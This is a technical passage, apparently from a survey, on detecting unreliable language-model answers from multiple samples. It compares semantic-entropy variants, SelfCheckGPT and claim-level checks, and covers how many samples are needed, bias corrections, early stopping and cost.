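Some of these choices matter little. Nikitin and colleagues found that default settings did about as well as settings chosen on graded questions. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, changing the scale from 0.1 to 100 changed the average AUROC on question answering by less than 0.01. Graded scores are also harder to interpret. An operator can see why the entropy is 0.80 by inspecting three clusters, but can't explain an SNNE of −2.9 as simply.

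### Which score ranks answers best

Published comparisons of these scores contradict each other. Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models from 2023 on five question sets. Kernel language entropy with the heat kernel had a higher AUROC than discrete semantic entropy in 77% of the 60 combinations of model and question set. For Llama 2 70B Chat on BioASQ, the AUROC was 0.87 for kernel language entropy and 0.75 for discrete semantic entropy.

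Nguyen and colleagues found no such advantage. In their averages, the same kernel method equalled discrete semantic entropy for two models and did slightly worse for the other four. Their own method, SNNE, was the best of the black-box methods, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.84, which were 0.01 to 0.04 above those of discrete semantic entropy. They measured both similarity and correctness by word overlap, which may have favoured their method, whereas Nikitin and colleagues used language models for both.

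McCabe and colleagues compared 11 scores on answers from five instruction-tuned models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, released in 2024 and 2025. They used four question sets and ten samples per question. For each combination of model and question set, they recorded which of two scores had the higher AUROC, allowing for random error, and combined these results into an overall ranking:

| Score | 95% interval for its rank |
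|---|---|
| Spectral count | 1–3 |
| Kernel language entropy | 1–3 |
| Hybrid count | 1–4 |
| Predictive entropy, which ignores meaning | 3–4 |
| Hybrid semantic entropy | 4–5 |
| SNNE | 6 |
| Plain count | 7–11 |
| Count corrected only for unseen meanings | 7–11 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 7–11 |
| Discrete semantic entropy corrected only for unseen meanings | 7–11 |
| Semantic entropy with token probabilities | 7–11 |

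The hybrid count is generally the larger of the spectral count and a count corrected for meanings absent from the samples. The hybrid entropy uses this count to adjust discrete semantic entropy. McCabe and colleagues conclude that an estimate of the number of meanings can perform comparably to much more complex scores.

The ranking suggests that graded similarity helps more than the correction for unseen meanings. The spectral count ranked at or near the top without a separate correction, and the count with only the correction ranked no better than the plain count. An operator who wants to replace the plain count could therefore start with the spectral count. The benefit might be small, because the ranking doesn't show how large the differences in AUROC were.

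The high rank of predictive entropy is surprising, because a similar score did much worse than semantic entropy in the original test. One possible explanation is that the judge often separates answers that mean the same thing. This would make semantic entropy less reliable but wouldn't affect predictive entropy, which doesn't use a judge.

Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, give evidence that the judge can matter more than the formula. They found that entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris" and a full sentence. They trained a small model to place correct answers to the same question close together and wrong answers further away. They then used it in place of the usual judge in several existing scores, on 18 combinations of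 model and question set, half of them with questions about images:

| Score | AUROC with an entailment model | AUROC with the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy with token probabilities | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy (heat kernel) | 0.677 | 0.756 |

When an entailment model judged whether answers shared a meaning, kernel language entropy had an AUROC 0.065 higher than discrete semantic entropy. Replacing the entailment model with a better judge raised the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy by 0.112 and cut the kernel method's advantage to 0.032. Graded similarity therefore seems to help partly by compensating for a judge that splits answers into too many meanings.

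No formula is likely to be best for every task. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (Agnimo, Korba and colleagues, 2026) ranked 46 uncertainty scores, including many that need access to the model's internals, on four tasks and three models from 2023. It compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and averages 0 for unrelated ones. Between different tasks on the same model, τ averaged only 0.09 to 0.13. A score that works well for short factual questions may therefore do poorly on summaries of a document. An operator can use the same samples to compare the vote share, the entropy and the spectral count on a few hundred graded questions from the intended task.

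## Checking one answer against other samples

Entropy and the number of distinct meanings measure how much the samples vary, while the share of samples in an answer's cluster measures how well the samples support that answer. A long answer needs a separate measure of support for each sentence or claim.

Suppose a model writes a biography containing 20 facts, and each fact has a 0.9 chance of appearing in the next sample. If the facts appear independently, the chance that all 20 do is 0.9^20, or about 0.12. Almost every sample would then form its own meaning cluster, whether the biography was good or bad. Scoring each statement separately avoids this problem and shows the reader which statements are doubtful.

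### How SelfCheckGPT works

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, introduced a method of this kind that needs only black-box access:

1. Generate the main answer at temperature 0.
2. Send the same request several more times at temperature 1.
3. Split the main answer into sentences.
4. Compare each sentence with every sample and combine the results into one score, where a higher score means that the sentence is more likely to be false.

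They tried five ways to make the comparison:

- *Embedding similarity.* A measure called BERTScore, which compares the embeddings of individual tokens, finds the most similar sentence in each sample. The score is 1 minus the average of these best similarities.
- *Question answering.* Small models write multiple-choice questions about the sentence, then answer them from the main answer and again from each sample. The score rises as more of the answers differ.
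- *Word frequencies.* A program counts how often each word occurs in the samples and the main answer together. The rarest word in the sentence determines the score.
- *Entailment.* A DeBERTa model estimates whether each sample entails or contradicts the sentence.
- *Prompting.* A language model reads each sample and answers yes or no to the question of whether it supports the sentence.

The entailment score for N samples is

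score = (1/N) Σ c_n / (e_n + c_n)

where c_n is the probability that sample n contradicts the sentence and e_n is the probability that it entails it. The formula leaves out the probability of the neutral label. The prompting score is

score = (1/N) Σ x_n

where x_n is 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0.5 for any other reply.

### One sentence worked by hand

Suppose a model writes a paragraph about the 1956 Summer Olympics that includes the true sentence "The equestrian events took place in Stockholm". The model then writes ten more paragraphs, of which five agree, one puts the equestrian events in Melbourne and four don't mention them.

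With the prompting score, the five supporting samples get 0 and the contradicting one gets 1. The four silent samples also get 1, because they don't support the sentence and the judge should answer "no". The score is 5/10 = 0.5, the same as it would be with five contradictions and no silent samples. If silent samples counted as 0.5, the score would be 0.3, and if the system ignored them, it would be 1/6, or about 0.17.

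The entailment score is less predictable for silent samples. Suppose c / (e + c) is 0.02 for each supporting sample and 0.98 for the contradicting one. For each silent sample, the model might give 0.94 to neutral, 0.04 to contradiction and 0.02 to entailment. Leaving out neutral gives each silent sample a score of 0.04 / 0.06 = 0.67, and the sentence scores 0.37. Swapping the two small probabilities would lower the sentence's score to 0.24. That change is larger than the one caused by the real contradiction, although the difference between the two small probabilities means almost nothing.

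Other samples may omit a claim because the model has no stable knowledge of the fact, or only because the fact is minor. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compared three rules for handling omissions on five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and two sets of questions. The first rule counted only entailment as support, so an omission counted against the claim. The second counted anything short of contradiction as support, and the third left out neutral, as in the formula above. The first rule gave the highest AUROC in all ten combinations of model and question set, which suggests that on these tasks, a claim the other samples omitted was more likely to be wrong.

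### How well each variant did

Manakul and colleagues tested the variants on 238 passages that GPT-3 wrote in the style of Wikipedia, mostly about people. They drew 20 extra samples for each passage. Annotators judged that 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences had major errors, 33.1% had minor errors and 27.0% were accurate.

The researchers measured performance with AUC-PR, the area under the precision–recall curve. For finding false sentences, precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the system flags. Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR depends on how common the target is. A random score gets about 73 out of 100 for finding false sentences here because 73% of the sentences are false. The last column gives the correlation between a passage's average score and its human ratings, multiplied by 100.

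| Score | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences | Correlation for passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73.0 | 27.0 | – |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 54.0 | 57.0 |
| Embedding similarity | 82.0 | 44.2 | 58.2 |
| Question answering | 84.3 | 48.1 | 61.1 |
| Word frequencies | 85.6 | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| Entailment | 92.5 | 66.1 | 74.1 |
| Prompting GPT-3.5 | 93.4 | 67.1 | 78.3 |

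Prompting worked best, but it took 38,160 judgements, which cost about $20 with GPT-3.5 and would have cost about $200 with GPT-3. Entailment did nearly as well with a much smaller model. The word-frequency score is even cheaper, and it beat embedding similarity and question answering.

Some passages were easy to detect because GPT-3 had invented everything in them. Without those passages, prompting had an AUC-PR of 53.2 for finding major errors, compared with 29.7 for random scoring.

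Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article. In the prompting version of the check, this raised the score for finding true sentences from 67.1 to 73.1. The model's samples were nearly as useful as a short reference text, although a complete article might have helped more.

### Asking new questions about each claim

A sentence can contain both true and false details, so later methods often split the text into claims. For their test on biographies, Farquhar and colleagues first considered regenerating each sentence from the text before it. The new sentences often turned to a different subject, such as family instead of profession, and the entropy would have counted this as uncertainty about the facts. They used questions instead:

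1. A language model lists the factual claims in the paragraph.
2. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer.
3. The original model gives three new short answers to each question, with the earlier part of the paragraph in the prompt.
4. The system computes the discrete semantic entropy of the three answers and the original claim together.
5. It averages the six entropies to get the claim's uncertainty.

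If more than half of the answers to a question contain a phrase such as "unknown" or "not available", the system gives that question the maximum uncertainty.

With four items, the claim and three new answers, the entropy is 0 if all agree, 0.56 for a 3–1 split and 1.39 if all differ. Because entropy measures only spread, it is 0.56 both when the three new answers agree with each other but contradict the claim and when two support the claim and one doesn't. The share of new answers that match the claim would separate these cases, since it is 0 in the first and 2/3 in the second.

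GPT-4 wrote biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage. The biographies contained 150 claims, of which the researchers judged 45 to be wrong. Discrete semantic entropy had a substantially higher AUROC and AURAC than two simpler checks. In the first, the researchers asked GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true. In the second, they also showed it the regenerated answers, asked ten times and took the share of "yes" replies. The second check was slightly more accurate than discrete semantic entropy once the system had rejected the most uncertain 20% of claims.

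The test was small and did not include a check of each claim against other complete biographies. Farquhar and colleagues say that most of the method's errors came from poorly aimed questions.

Bouchard and colleagues later made the missing comparison. They split answers into smaller claims, about 25 per answer, and wrote one question for each claim. To check a claim against whole samples, they generated ten extra answers to the original request and averaged the probability that each one entailed the claim. The table gives the range of AUROC across five models for the best version of each method.

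| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Claims checked against whole samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claims checked with new questions | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Sentences checked against whole samples | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

Very small claims are hard to turn into good questions. From the claim "Katherine Ryan was an actor", a model might write "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" She is also a comedian, writer and presenter, so the answers can differ without any of them being wrong. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" avoids this problem but contains the answer. Farquhar and colleagues used larger claims and more questions, so their method may work better than this version. Checking claims against whole samples is still the better starting point, because it was more accurate and requires far fewer calls to the model.

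### Changing the question or the model

All these checks can fail if the model repeats an error in every sample. Some methods therefore change the prompt or use another model.

In *SAC3*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, "Is 3691 a prime number?" It answered "no" every time, although it gave different false factors. When they reworded the question as "Are the only factors of 3691 itself and one?", it correctly answered "yes". Because the error depended on the wording, resampling answers to the original question would have missed it.

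One method uses a language model to write ten rewordings of the question and discards any that change its meaning. The model under test answers each remaining version, and the score is the share of new question–answer pairs that differ in meaning from the original pair. The method compares pairs rather than answers alone because the same belief can lead to opposite replies when the question is reworded. For example, "no" to "Is 3691 prime?" agrees with "yes" to "Does 3691 have factors other than 1 and itself?"

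Rewording raised AUROC from 0.659 to 0.994 on questions about prime numbers and from 0.561 to 0.997 on questions about US senators. These tests were unusually easy. The correct answer was always "yes" for the primes and "no" for the senators, and the researchers wrote the wrong answers themselves. The results on open questions, with GPT-3.5's own answers graded by hand, are more realistic:

| Check | HotpotQA | Natural Questions |
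|---|---|---|
| Resampling the same question | 0.742 | 0.705 |
| Rewording the question | 0.813 | 0.772 |
| Also asking a second model, Guanaco-33B | 0.870 | 0.772 |

The second model helped on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, but added nothing on Natural Questions. In a test that contained only wrong answers about senators, adding Guanaco lowered the detection rate from 97.0% with rewording alone to 85.6%, because Guanaco refused to answer many of the questions.

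A long answer can also be consistent because its later claims build on an early mistake. A model that gets a person's profession wrong in the first sentence, for example, will usually describe a career to match. In *IUQ*, Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) show a case in which several sampled biographies agreed on such an invented career, but the model gave conflicting answers when asked about the profession alone.

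Their method asks up to three questions about each claim without showing the model its earlier text. If the answers contradict the claim or earlier claims, the method lowers its confidence score for that claim and for the claims that follow it. On biographies, average AUROC over six models was 0.864, compared with 0.833 when each claim was scored by the share of samples that support it. On a broader set of topics, it was 0.740 compared with 0.723. The extra questions therefore helped, but most of the signal was already in the samples. For GPT-4o, the questions added about 126 short answers per long answer.

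If a model repeats a false claim no matter how the question is asked, rewording the question or asking separate questions won't reveal the error. A second model helps only if it doesn't make the same error.

### Other tasks and newer models

Biographies suit these checks because most of their claims can be judged separately. Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues (2026), in *SelfCheck-Eval*, compared them with mathematics. GPT-4o wrote five solutions to each of 998 problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult school competition. The researchers graded one solution per problem and checked it as a whole against the others. These are some of the AUC-PR results, with the biographies of Manakul and colleagues for comparison:

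| Check | False sentences in biographies | True sentences in biographies | Wrong solutions | Correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 73 | 27 | 86 | 14 |
| Word frequencies | 85.6 | 58.5 | 85.7 | 14.9 |
| Prompting GPT-3.5 | 93.4 | 67.1 | 95.7 | 57.0 |
| Prompting GPT-4o | 94.0 | 74.1 | 93.9 | 24.3 |
| Prompting Llama 3.1 8B | 92.9 | 70.7 | 94.8 | 37.8 |

Muhammed and colleagues conclude that the checks detect wrong mathematics well but rarely recognise correct mathematics. Much of this contrast arises because about 86% of the solutions contained an error, so the word-frequency score of 85.7 for finding wrong solutions is no better than chance. A fairer conclusion is that most of the checks ranked solutions much worse than they ranked sentences about people. GPT-4o was the best judge of biographies but the worst of the three language models on mathematics.

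Two solutions can share most of their steps and still end in different numbers, so the vote share of the final answers is a better guide here than similarity between whole solutions.

The best variant also changes with the task. In the *OpenHalDet* (2026) results for Llama 3.1 8B, the entailment variant scored 81 out of 100 on mathematics, 53 on science and 55 on code. The embedding variant scored 73, 74 and 67 on the same tasks. An operator who chose the entailment variant because of its results on biographies would have done worse on science and code than one who chose the embedding variant.

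The prompting variant can also do worse than checking only the key facts in each answer. On a set of web questions, *Consistency Is the Key* (2025) reports an AUC-PR of 0.54 for prompting with five samples and 0.66 for the key-fact check, which covered an average of about three facts per answer and took about the same time. Both tests used Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, so current models may give different results.

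### Dropping a claim or withholding the answer

A system that scores each claim separately can abstain from part of an answer. Bouchard and colleagues tested a method that drops every claim below a confidence threshold and has a language model rewrite the answer from the remaining claims. Coverage then means the share of claims the system keeps.

In biographies written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, dropping the less confident half of the claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. A typical answer of 25 claims has 18 right and 7 wrong before filtering, and about 11 right and 1 wrong after. The filter removes about six of the seven errors, but more than half of the claims it removes are correct.

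The rewritten answer may also look more trustworthy than it should, because the reader can't see what is missing. Bouchard and colleagues' software therefore also reports the original answer and the score of every claim. Flagging doubtful claims in the text would also keep them visible. A system can also make a claim vaguer instead of deleting it, for example by replacing a full date with the year. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* describes one method that makes claims vaguer.

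To decide whether to withhold a whole answer, a system needs a single score for it. Manakul and colleagues average the sentence scores, but an average can hide a serious error. If seven sentences score 0.1 and one scores 0.9, the average is only 0.2. A system could instead use the worst score and withhold the answer because of that one sentence. When Bouchard and colleagues used the worst score, the correlation between the answer's score and its share of correct claims fell by 0.10 to 0.17 on average. They still suggest it for high-risk uses, where a single unsupported claim matters more than the average.

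The system can drop a doubtful claim or withhold the whole answer, depending on whether the rest of the answer relies on that claim. A biography is still useful without a doubtful date, so the system can leave the date out. In a mathematical proof, later steps rely on earlier ones, so a doubtful step is a reason to withhold the whole answer.

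## How many samples are needed

The number of samples a system needs depends on how it uses the agreement score. Measuring a model's vote share or entropy accurately can take a hundred samples. Ranking questions by the score takes fewer, because inaccurate estimates can still put most questions in the right order. Deciding whether one score is above a threshold takes a few samples if the true value is far from the threshold, but can take hundreds if it is close.

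### The error in a vote share

Suppose a model gives an answer with probability p. The share of n samples that match this answer varies from one set of samples to the next, and the standard error measures the typical size of the variation:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

If p is 0.7, as it is for Melbourne, the standard error is 0.20 with 5 samples, 0.14 with 10 and 0.05 with 100. Halving the standard error takes four times as many samples. Another ten samples for the Olympic question would give Melbourne a share of 0.5 or less about 15% of the time.

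Unanimous samples can also be misleading. The chance that all n samples give the answer is pⁿ:

| True share | 3 samples | 5 samples | 10 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 0.9 | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Three matching answers are weak evidence that the model nearly always gives that answer. A rule that requires unanimity becomes stricter as the number of samples grows, so an operator who goes from five samples to ten will see the system abstain more often, even though the model hasn't changed.

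The number of samples also limits how finely a threshold can be set. With five samples, the top share can only be 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so thresholds of 0.65 and 0.75 lead to the same decisions. The strictest rule is unanimity among the five, which still accepts 17% of answers with a true share of 0.7. To accept a share of 0.95 without requiring unanimity, a system needs at least 20 samples.

### Thresholds and rankings

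Suppose a system shows an answer if at least 60% of the samples match it. The table gives the chance of a wrong decision for two answers whose true shares are 0.1 above and 0.1 below this threshold:

| Samples | Withholds the answer with true share 0.7 | Shows the answer with true share 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 16% | 50% |
| 10 | 15% | 38% |
| 20 | 11% | 25% |
| 100 | 1% | 3% |

Going from five samples to ten helps only a little here. To put the true share p two standard errors away from the threshold t, the system needs about

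n = 4p(1 − p) / (p − t)²

With a threshold of 0.6, a share of 0.7 requires 84 samples, but a share of 0.9 requires only 4. Few systems should draw 84 samples to settle a close case. Where agreement tracks correctness, an answer just above the threshold is about as likely to be right as one just below it, so misjudging which side an answer falls on does little harm.

The number of samples needed to rank two questions correctly depends on how far apart their answers' true shares are. If one answer has a true share of 0.9 and another has 0.7, their sample shares rank them correctly 71% of the time with 3 samples, 78% with 5 and 87% with 10, counting a tie as half. If the true shares are 0.95 and 0.4, five samples rank them correctly 98% of the time. AUROC averages over many pairs of questions, so a few samples can produce a good AUROC when most right answers have much higher true shares than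 most wrong ones.

### Why entropy comes out too low

Discrete semantic entropy puts the sample shares into the entropy formula as if they were the true probabilities. This plug-in estimate is too low on average. One reason is that meanings missing from the samples add nothing to the sum. "Stockholm", with a probability of 0.1, is absent from 35% of sets of ten samples and from 59% of sets of five. Even when every meaning appears, chance variation in the shares lowers the estimate on average.

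For K possible meanings, the plug-in estimate is too low by about

(K − 1) / (2n)

With three meanings and ten samples, this is 2/20 = 0.10. The approximation gets worse when there are more meanings than samples. The next table gives exact averages for the Olympic question and for an invented question with 20 equally likely answers:

| Samples | Olympic question | 20 equally likely answers |
|---|---|---|
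| 5 | 0.58 | 1.48 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 2.01 |
| 50 | 0.78 | 2.78 |
| No limit | 0.80 | 3.00 |

Unseen meanings are common even for ordinary questions. McCabe and colleagues consider a model whose second most common meaning is half as likely as the first, the third a third as likely, and so on. With only five such meanings, the rarest would appear less than once on average in ten samples. In real answers, they found that discrete semantic entropy at typical sample sizes was on average lower than an estimate from 100 samples, and the version that uses token probabilities was also too low.

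### Estimating what the samples missed

Ecologists have the same problem when they count the species in a forest from a few captured animals. Their standard solution, the Good–Turing estimate, needs only the number of meanings that appear exactly once, f₁. McCabe and Huang (2026), in *SENECA*, note that it can be understood as a leave-one-out method:

1. Remove one sample and check whether its meaning appears among the others.
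2. Put it back and repeat this for every sample.
3. The meaning is missing from the others only if it appeared exactly once, which happens for f₁ of the n samples.
4. The chance that a further sample has a new meaning is therefore about f₁ / n.

Coverage, the total probability of the meanings already seen, is estimated as 1 − f₁ / n. In the Olympic example, only "Stockholm" appears once, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Dividing the three observed meanings by 0.9 gives an estimate of 3.3 meanings in total. This assumes that unseen meanings are about as probable as seen ones. They are usually rarer, so the same missing probability could be spread over many more of them.

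A correction to the entropy, which Chao and Shen published in 2003, uses coverage in two ways. It multiplies each share by 0.9, which leaves room for unseen meanings and gives 0.63, 0.18 and 0.09. It then divides each meaning's term by the chance that the meaning appears at all in ten samples, which is almost 1 for Melbourne, 0.86 for Sydney and 0.61 for Stockholm:

0.29 / 1.00 + 0.31 / 0.86 + 0.22 / 0.61 ≈ 1.00

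The division gives extra weight to rare meanings when they appear, to make up for the sets of samples that miss them. In this example the correction makes the estimate worse, because the uncorrected estimate already equaled the true entropy of 0.80. These ten samples happen to match the model's probabilities exactly, which is unusual.

The Good–Turing count equals the plain count if every meaning appears at least twice, and it is undefined if every sample has a different meaning, because coverage is then 0. McCabe and colleagues address both weaknesses with a hybrid count, which uses the spectral count in the second case and otherwise the larger of the spectral and Good–Turing counts. The Olympic answers had a spectral count of 3.28 and a Good–Turing count of 3.33, so their hybrid count is 3.33. To compute the hybrid entropy, McCabe and colleagues divide the number of observed meanings by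 the hybrid count and use the result as the coverage in the Chao–Shen formula.

They tested the hybrid entropy by drawing 100 answers per question and using the semantic entropy of all 100, computed with token probabilities, as the reference. The table shows the mean squared error of the plug-in estimate and then the hybrid, each from ten samples. POTATO is their own set of questions with several right answers.

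| Questions | Gemma 2 9B | Gemma 3 12B | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Phi 3.5 3.8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.46 → 0.30 | 0.09 → 0.06 | 0.68 → 0.45 | 0.59 → 0.39 | 0.61 → 0.39 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.68 → 0.43 | 0.18 → 0.12 | 0.78 → 0.50 | 1.37 → 0.68 | 1.43 → 0.75 |
| POTATO | 0.39 → 0.27 | 0.35 → 0.24 | 0.62 → 0.42 | 1.71 → 0.71 | 1.91 → 0.73 |
| BioASQ | 1.64 → 0.78 | 1.79 → 0.69 | 1.68 → 0.80 | 2.04 → 0.73 | 1.82 → 0.83 |

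The hybrid had the lower error in all 20 combinations, by 31% to 64%, but the remaining error is large. On BioASQ, a mean squared error of 0.7 to 0.8 corresponds to a typical error of almost 0.9, while an uncorrected entropy from ten samples can't exceed 2.30. The reference is itself a plug-in estimate, so it is probably a little too low. McCabe and colleagues defend it by showing that each additional ten samples added very little information well before the hundredth.

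The correction can also be much too large. On three POTATO questions, the first ten samples from Gemma 3 happened to include a rare second meaning, and the corrected entropy was roughly ten times the reference.

McCabe and Huang's SENECA is a different correction for a fixed number of samples. It starts with a guess, m, for the total probability of the unseen meanings. It multiplies the observed shares by 1 − m, divides m equally among the estimated number of unseen meanings, and calculates how much probability ten samples from this distribution would miss on average. SENECA's estimate is the value of m that equals this average. For the Olympic samples and one unseen meaning, that value is about 0.095, close to the Good–Turing estimate of 0.1.

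In simulations with ten samples and more than ten possible labels, SENECA had the lowest average error of eight estimators for all eight families of distributions. Its root-mean-square error was 0.49 to 0.60, compared with 0.81 to 1.39 for the plug-in estimate. The benefit for detecting wrong answers was much smaller. McCabe and Huang tested five language models on six question sets and found that several corrected entropies, including SENECA, had a higher combined AUROC than discrete semantic entropy. The combined AUROCs of five of these corrections differed by at most about 0.00055. An operator who only wants to rank questions therefore has little reason to look for the most accurate entropy estimator.

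### Stopping early

A system doesn't have to draw the same number of samples for every question. Suppose it draws up to ten samples and answers if at least seven match the greedy answer. It can stop as soon as seven samples match or four don't, because the rest can't change the decision. This takes 7.7 samples on average if each sample has a 90% chance of matching, and 5.7 if the chance is 30%.

Saving more samples requires stopping before the outcome is certain, and a careless rule will then stop on lucky runs. If the model gives an answer with probability 0.5, the chance that five particular samples all match it is 3%, but the chance of five matches in a row somewhere among 20 samples is 25%. A system that checks after every sample and stops at the first such run would therefore often overestimate agreement.

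*Strategic Self-Consistency* (2026) describes ASC, a 2023 stopping rule that approximates the probability that the most common answer so far is the one the model is most likely to give. With only two possible answers and no prior preference between them, this probability is 94% after three matching samples and 97% after four. A system that required 95% would stop after four matching samples, but with one dissenting answer it would continue until the split reached 6–1. The rule doesn't measure how large the top answer's share is, so a system that abstains when that share is below 0.8 would need more samples.

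Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *BARS*, add a refusal to this kind of rule. Their system stops early after a long enough run of identical answers, uses the rest of its budget and takes a majority vote, or refuses because the budget seems too small to identify the favourite. For the majority vote, they bound the chance of picking the wrong favourite by

(K − 1) × e^(−NΔ²/2)

where K is the number of possible answers, N is the number of samples left and Δ is the gap between the two highest true shares. For the Olympic question, with a gap of 0.5, a guarantee of at most 5% takes 30 samples. A gap of 0.1 would take 738. The bound is cautious, since Melbourne would lead outright in about 95% of sets of only ten samples. Liu and colleagues also prove, for two possible answers, that no rule can avoid a cost that grows with 1/Δ².

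Their language model tests used a version without these guarantees, because the guaranteed version could not have worked within a realistic budget. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, it drew 22.3% fewer samples than a fixed eight, or about 6.2 per question, but abstained on 18.8% of the questions. On MATH, a set of harder competition problems, 82.5% of the answers it gave were correct, but it abstained on half of the difficult questions.

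Some tests stay valid however often the system checks the results. Ota, Iwase and colleagues (2026), in *CITE*, provide one that tests whether an answer chosen in advance is the model's most common answer. It doesn't require a list of the possible answers. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) tests whether an answer's true share exceeds one half, which is closer to a threshold for abstention. The number of samples depends on a measure of the distance between the true share θ and one half:

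d = θ ln(2θ) + (1 − θ) ln(2(1 − θ))

With a 5% error rate, the test needs very roughly ln 20 / d samples. That is about 8 samples when the share is 0.9, 36 when it is 0.7 and 600 when it is 0.55.

None of these tests can show that the leading answer is right. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) proves that the chance of a vote picking a wrong answer falls exponentially with the number of samples if the right answer is the model's most likely one. If a wrong answer is the most likely, more samples only strengthen the agreement on it.

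### Adapting the samples to the entropy

Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, apply adaptive sampling to semantic entropy. Their method keeps a probability distribution over the possible values of the entropy and draws more samples until the variance of that distribution is small enough. In the simplest version, each of K possible meanings starts with half an imaginary sample. If a_k is the count for meaning k plus 0.5, and A is the sum of these values, the expected entropy is

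ψ(A + 1) − Σ (a_k / A) ψ(a_k + 1)

where ψ is the digamma function, which is close to a logarithm for large values. The Olympic counts of 7, 2 and 1 give 0.80 if there are three possible meanings and 1.01 if there are five. The number of possible meanings is usually unknown, so the full method averages over several values, weighted by how often each occurred on a separate set of questions.

The full method also uses the probabilities of the sampled texts. If a single sample is "Melbourne" and the model gives that text a probability of 0.49, the meaning "Melbourne" has a probability of at least 0.49. Also sampling "Melbourne, Australia", which has the same meaning, raises this minimum to 0.69.

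Ciosek and colleagues tested three models with 3 to 24 billion parameters on four question sets. On average, their method needed 59% as many samples as earlier estimates of semantic entropy to reach the same AUROC. Users with black-box access shouldn't expect the same reduction, because Ciosek and colleagues describe the text probabilities as key to their good results. The simplest version of the method uses only counts, but they did not report separately how much it reduced the number of samples needed.

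### Five samples or fifty

Farquhar and colleagues used ten samples in their main experiment, but their blog post about it advises that "5 or so is plenty". The fixed-budget results of Ciosek and colleagues largely support this. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 2 7B Chat, averaged over the four question sets:

| Samples | Discrete semantic entropy | Bayesian estimate with text probabilities |
|---|---|---|
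| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.81 |

Discrete semantic entropy is always 0 with one sample, so it can't rank questions. Most of the improvement comes by the fifth sample. The Bayesian estimate's average AUROC across all three models rose from 0.781 with five samples to 0.797 with ten.

Results for code are similar. *Functional Entropy* (2026) grouped programs by what they do and varied the number of samples from one to ten. In Python, Java and SQL, most models' AUROC with five samples was within 0.01 to 0.02 of their AUROC with ten.

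Other results favour more samples. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) chose ten samples as the best compromise between accuracy and computation. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) found that AUROC on 3,000 questions about images generally improved for every method as the number of samples rose from 2 to 50.

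The advice to use five samples can hold even though entropy keeps rising up to 50 samples and beyond. In the earlier table, going from 5 to 50 samples raises the average entropy from 1.48 to 2.78 for the question with 20 answers, and from 0.58 to 0.78 for the Olympic question. Both five-sample values are too low, but they are already in the right order. More samples still help to separate questions with similar entropies and to break ties, which are common with five samples because they can produce only 7 different entropies, far fewer than ten can.

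Missing the rare meanings can be an advantage. Suppose a model gives one answer 85% of the time and 15 others 1% of the time each. The true entropy is 0.83, which is higher than the 0.69 of an even split between two answers. With five samples, the entropy estimates average 0.36 and 0.58, which reverses the order. The reversed order is better for a system that shows only the most common answer if the model is calibrated, because an answer with a share of 0.85 is more likely to be right than one with a share of 0.5.

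The bias does matter if an operator changes the number of samples and keeps the old threshold. With an entropy threshold of 0.75, the Olympic question's average entropy is low enough for the model to answer at ten samples but too high at 50. Five samples are a reasonable start for ranking questions, and ten are safer if the operator also wants a more precise vote share or a vote-share threshold between 0.8 and 1. Estimating the entropy itself requires a bias correction, many more samples, or both.

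### What ten samples cost

Ten samples cost about ten times as much as one answer, before any judging. If the judge compares every pair in both directions, the number of calls grows roughly with the square of the number of samples:

| Samples | Pairs | Judge calls |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 45 | 90 |
| 50 | 1,225 | 2,450 |

The clustering procedure usually needs far fewer calls, at most 22 for the Olympic answers. A system that only needs the share of samples matching one chosen answer makes ten comparisons, and exact matching needs no judge.

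Whether the samples or the judging costs more depends mainly on the length of the answers. Suppose an output token costs five times as much as an input token, the question has 100 tokens, and each judge call reads 150 tokens and writes one. The same model generates and judges the answers, but it judges without reasoning first. In units of one input token, the costs are:

| | Short answer (20 tokens) | Reasoning and answer (2,000 tokens) |
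|---|---|---|
| One answer | 200 | 10,100 |
| Ten samples | 2,000 | 101,000 |
| Ten samples and 22 judge calls | 5,410 | 104,410 |
| Ten samples and 90 judge calls | 15,950 | 114,950 |

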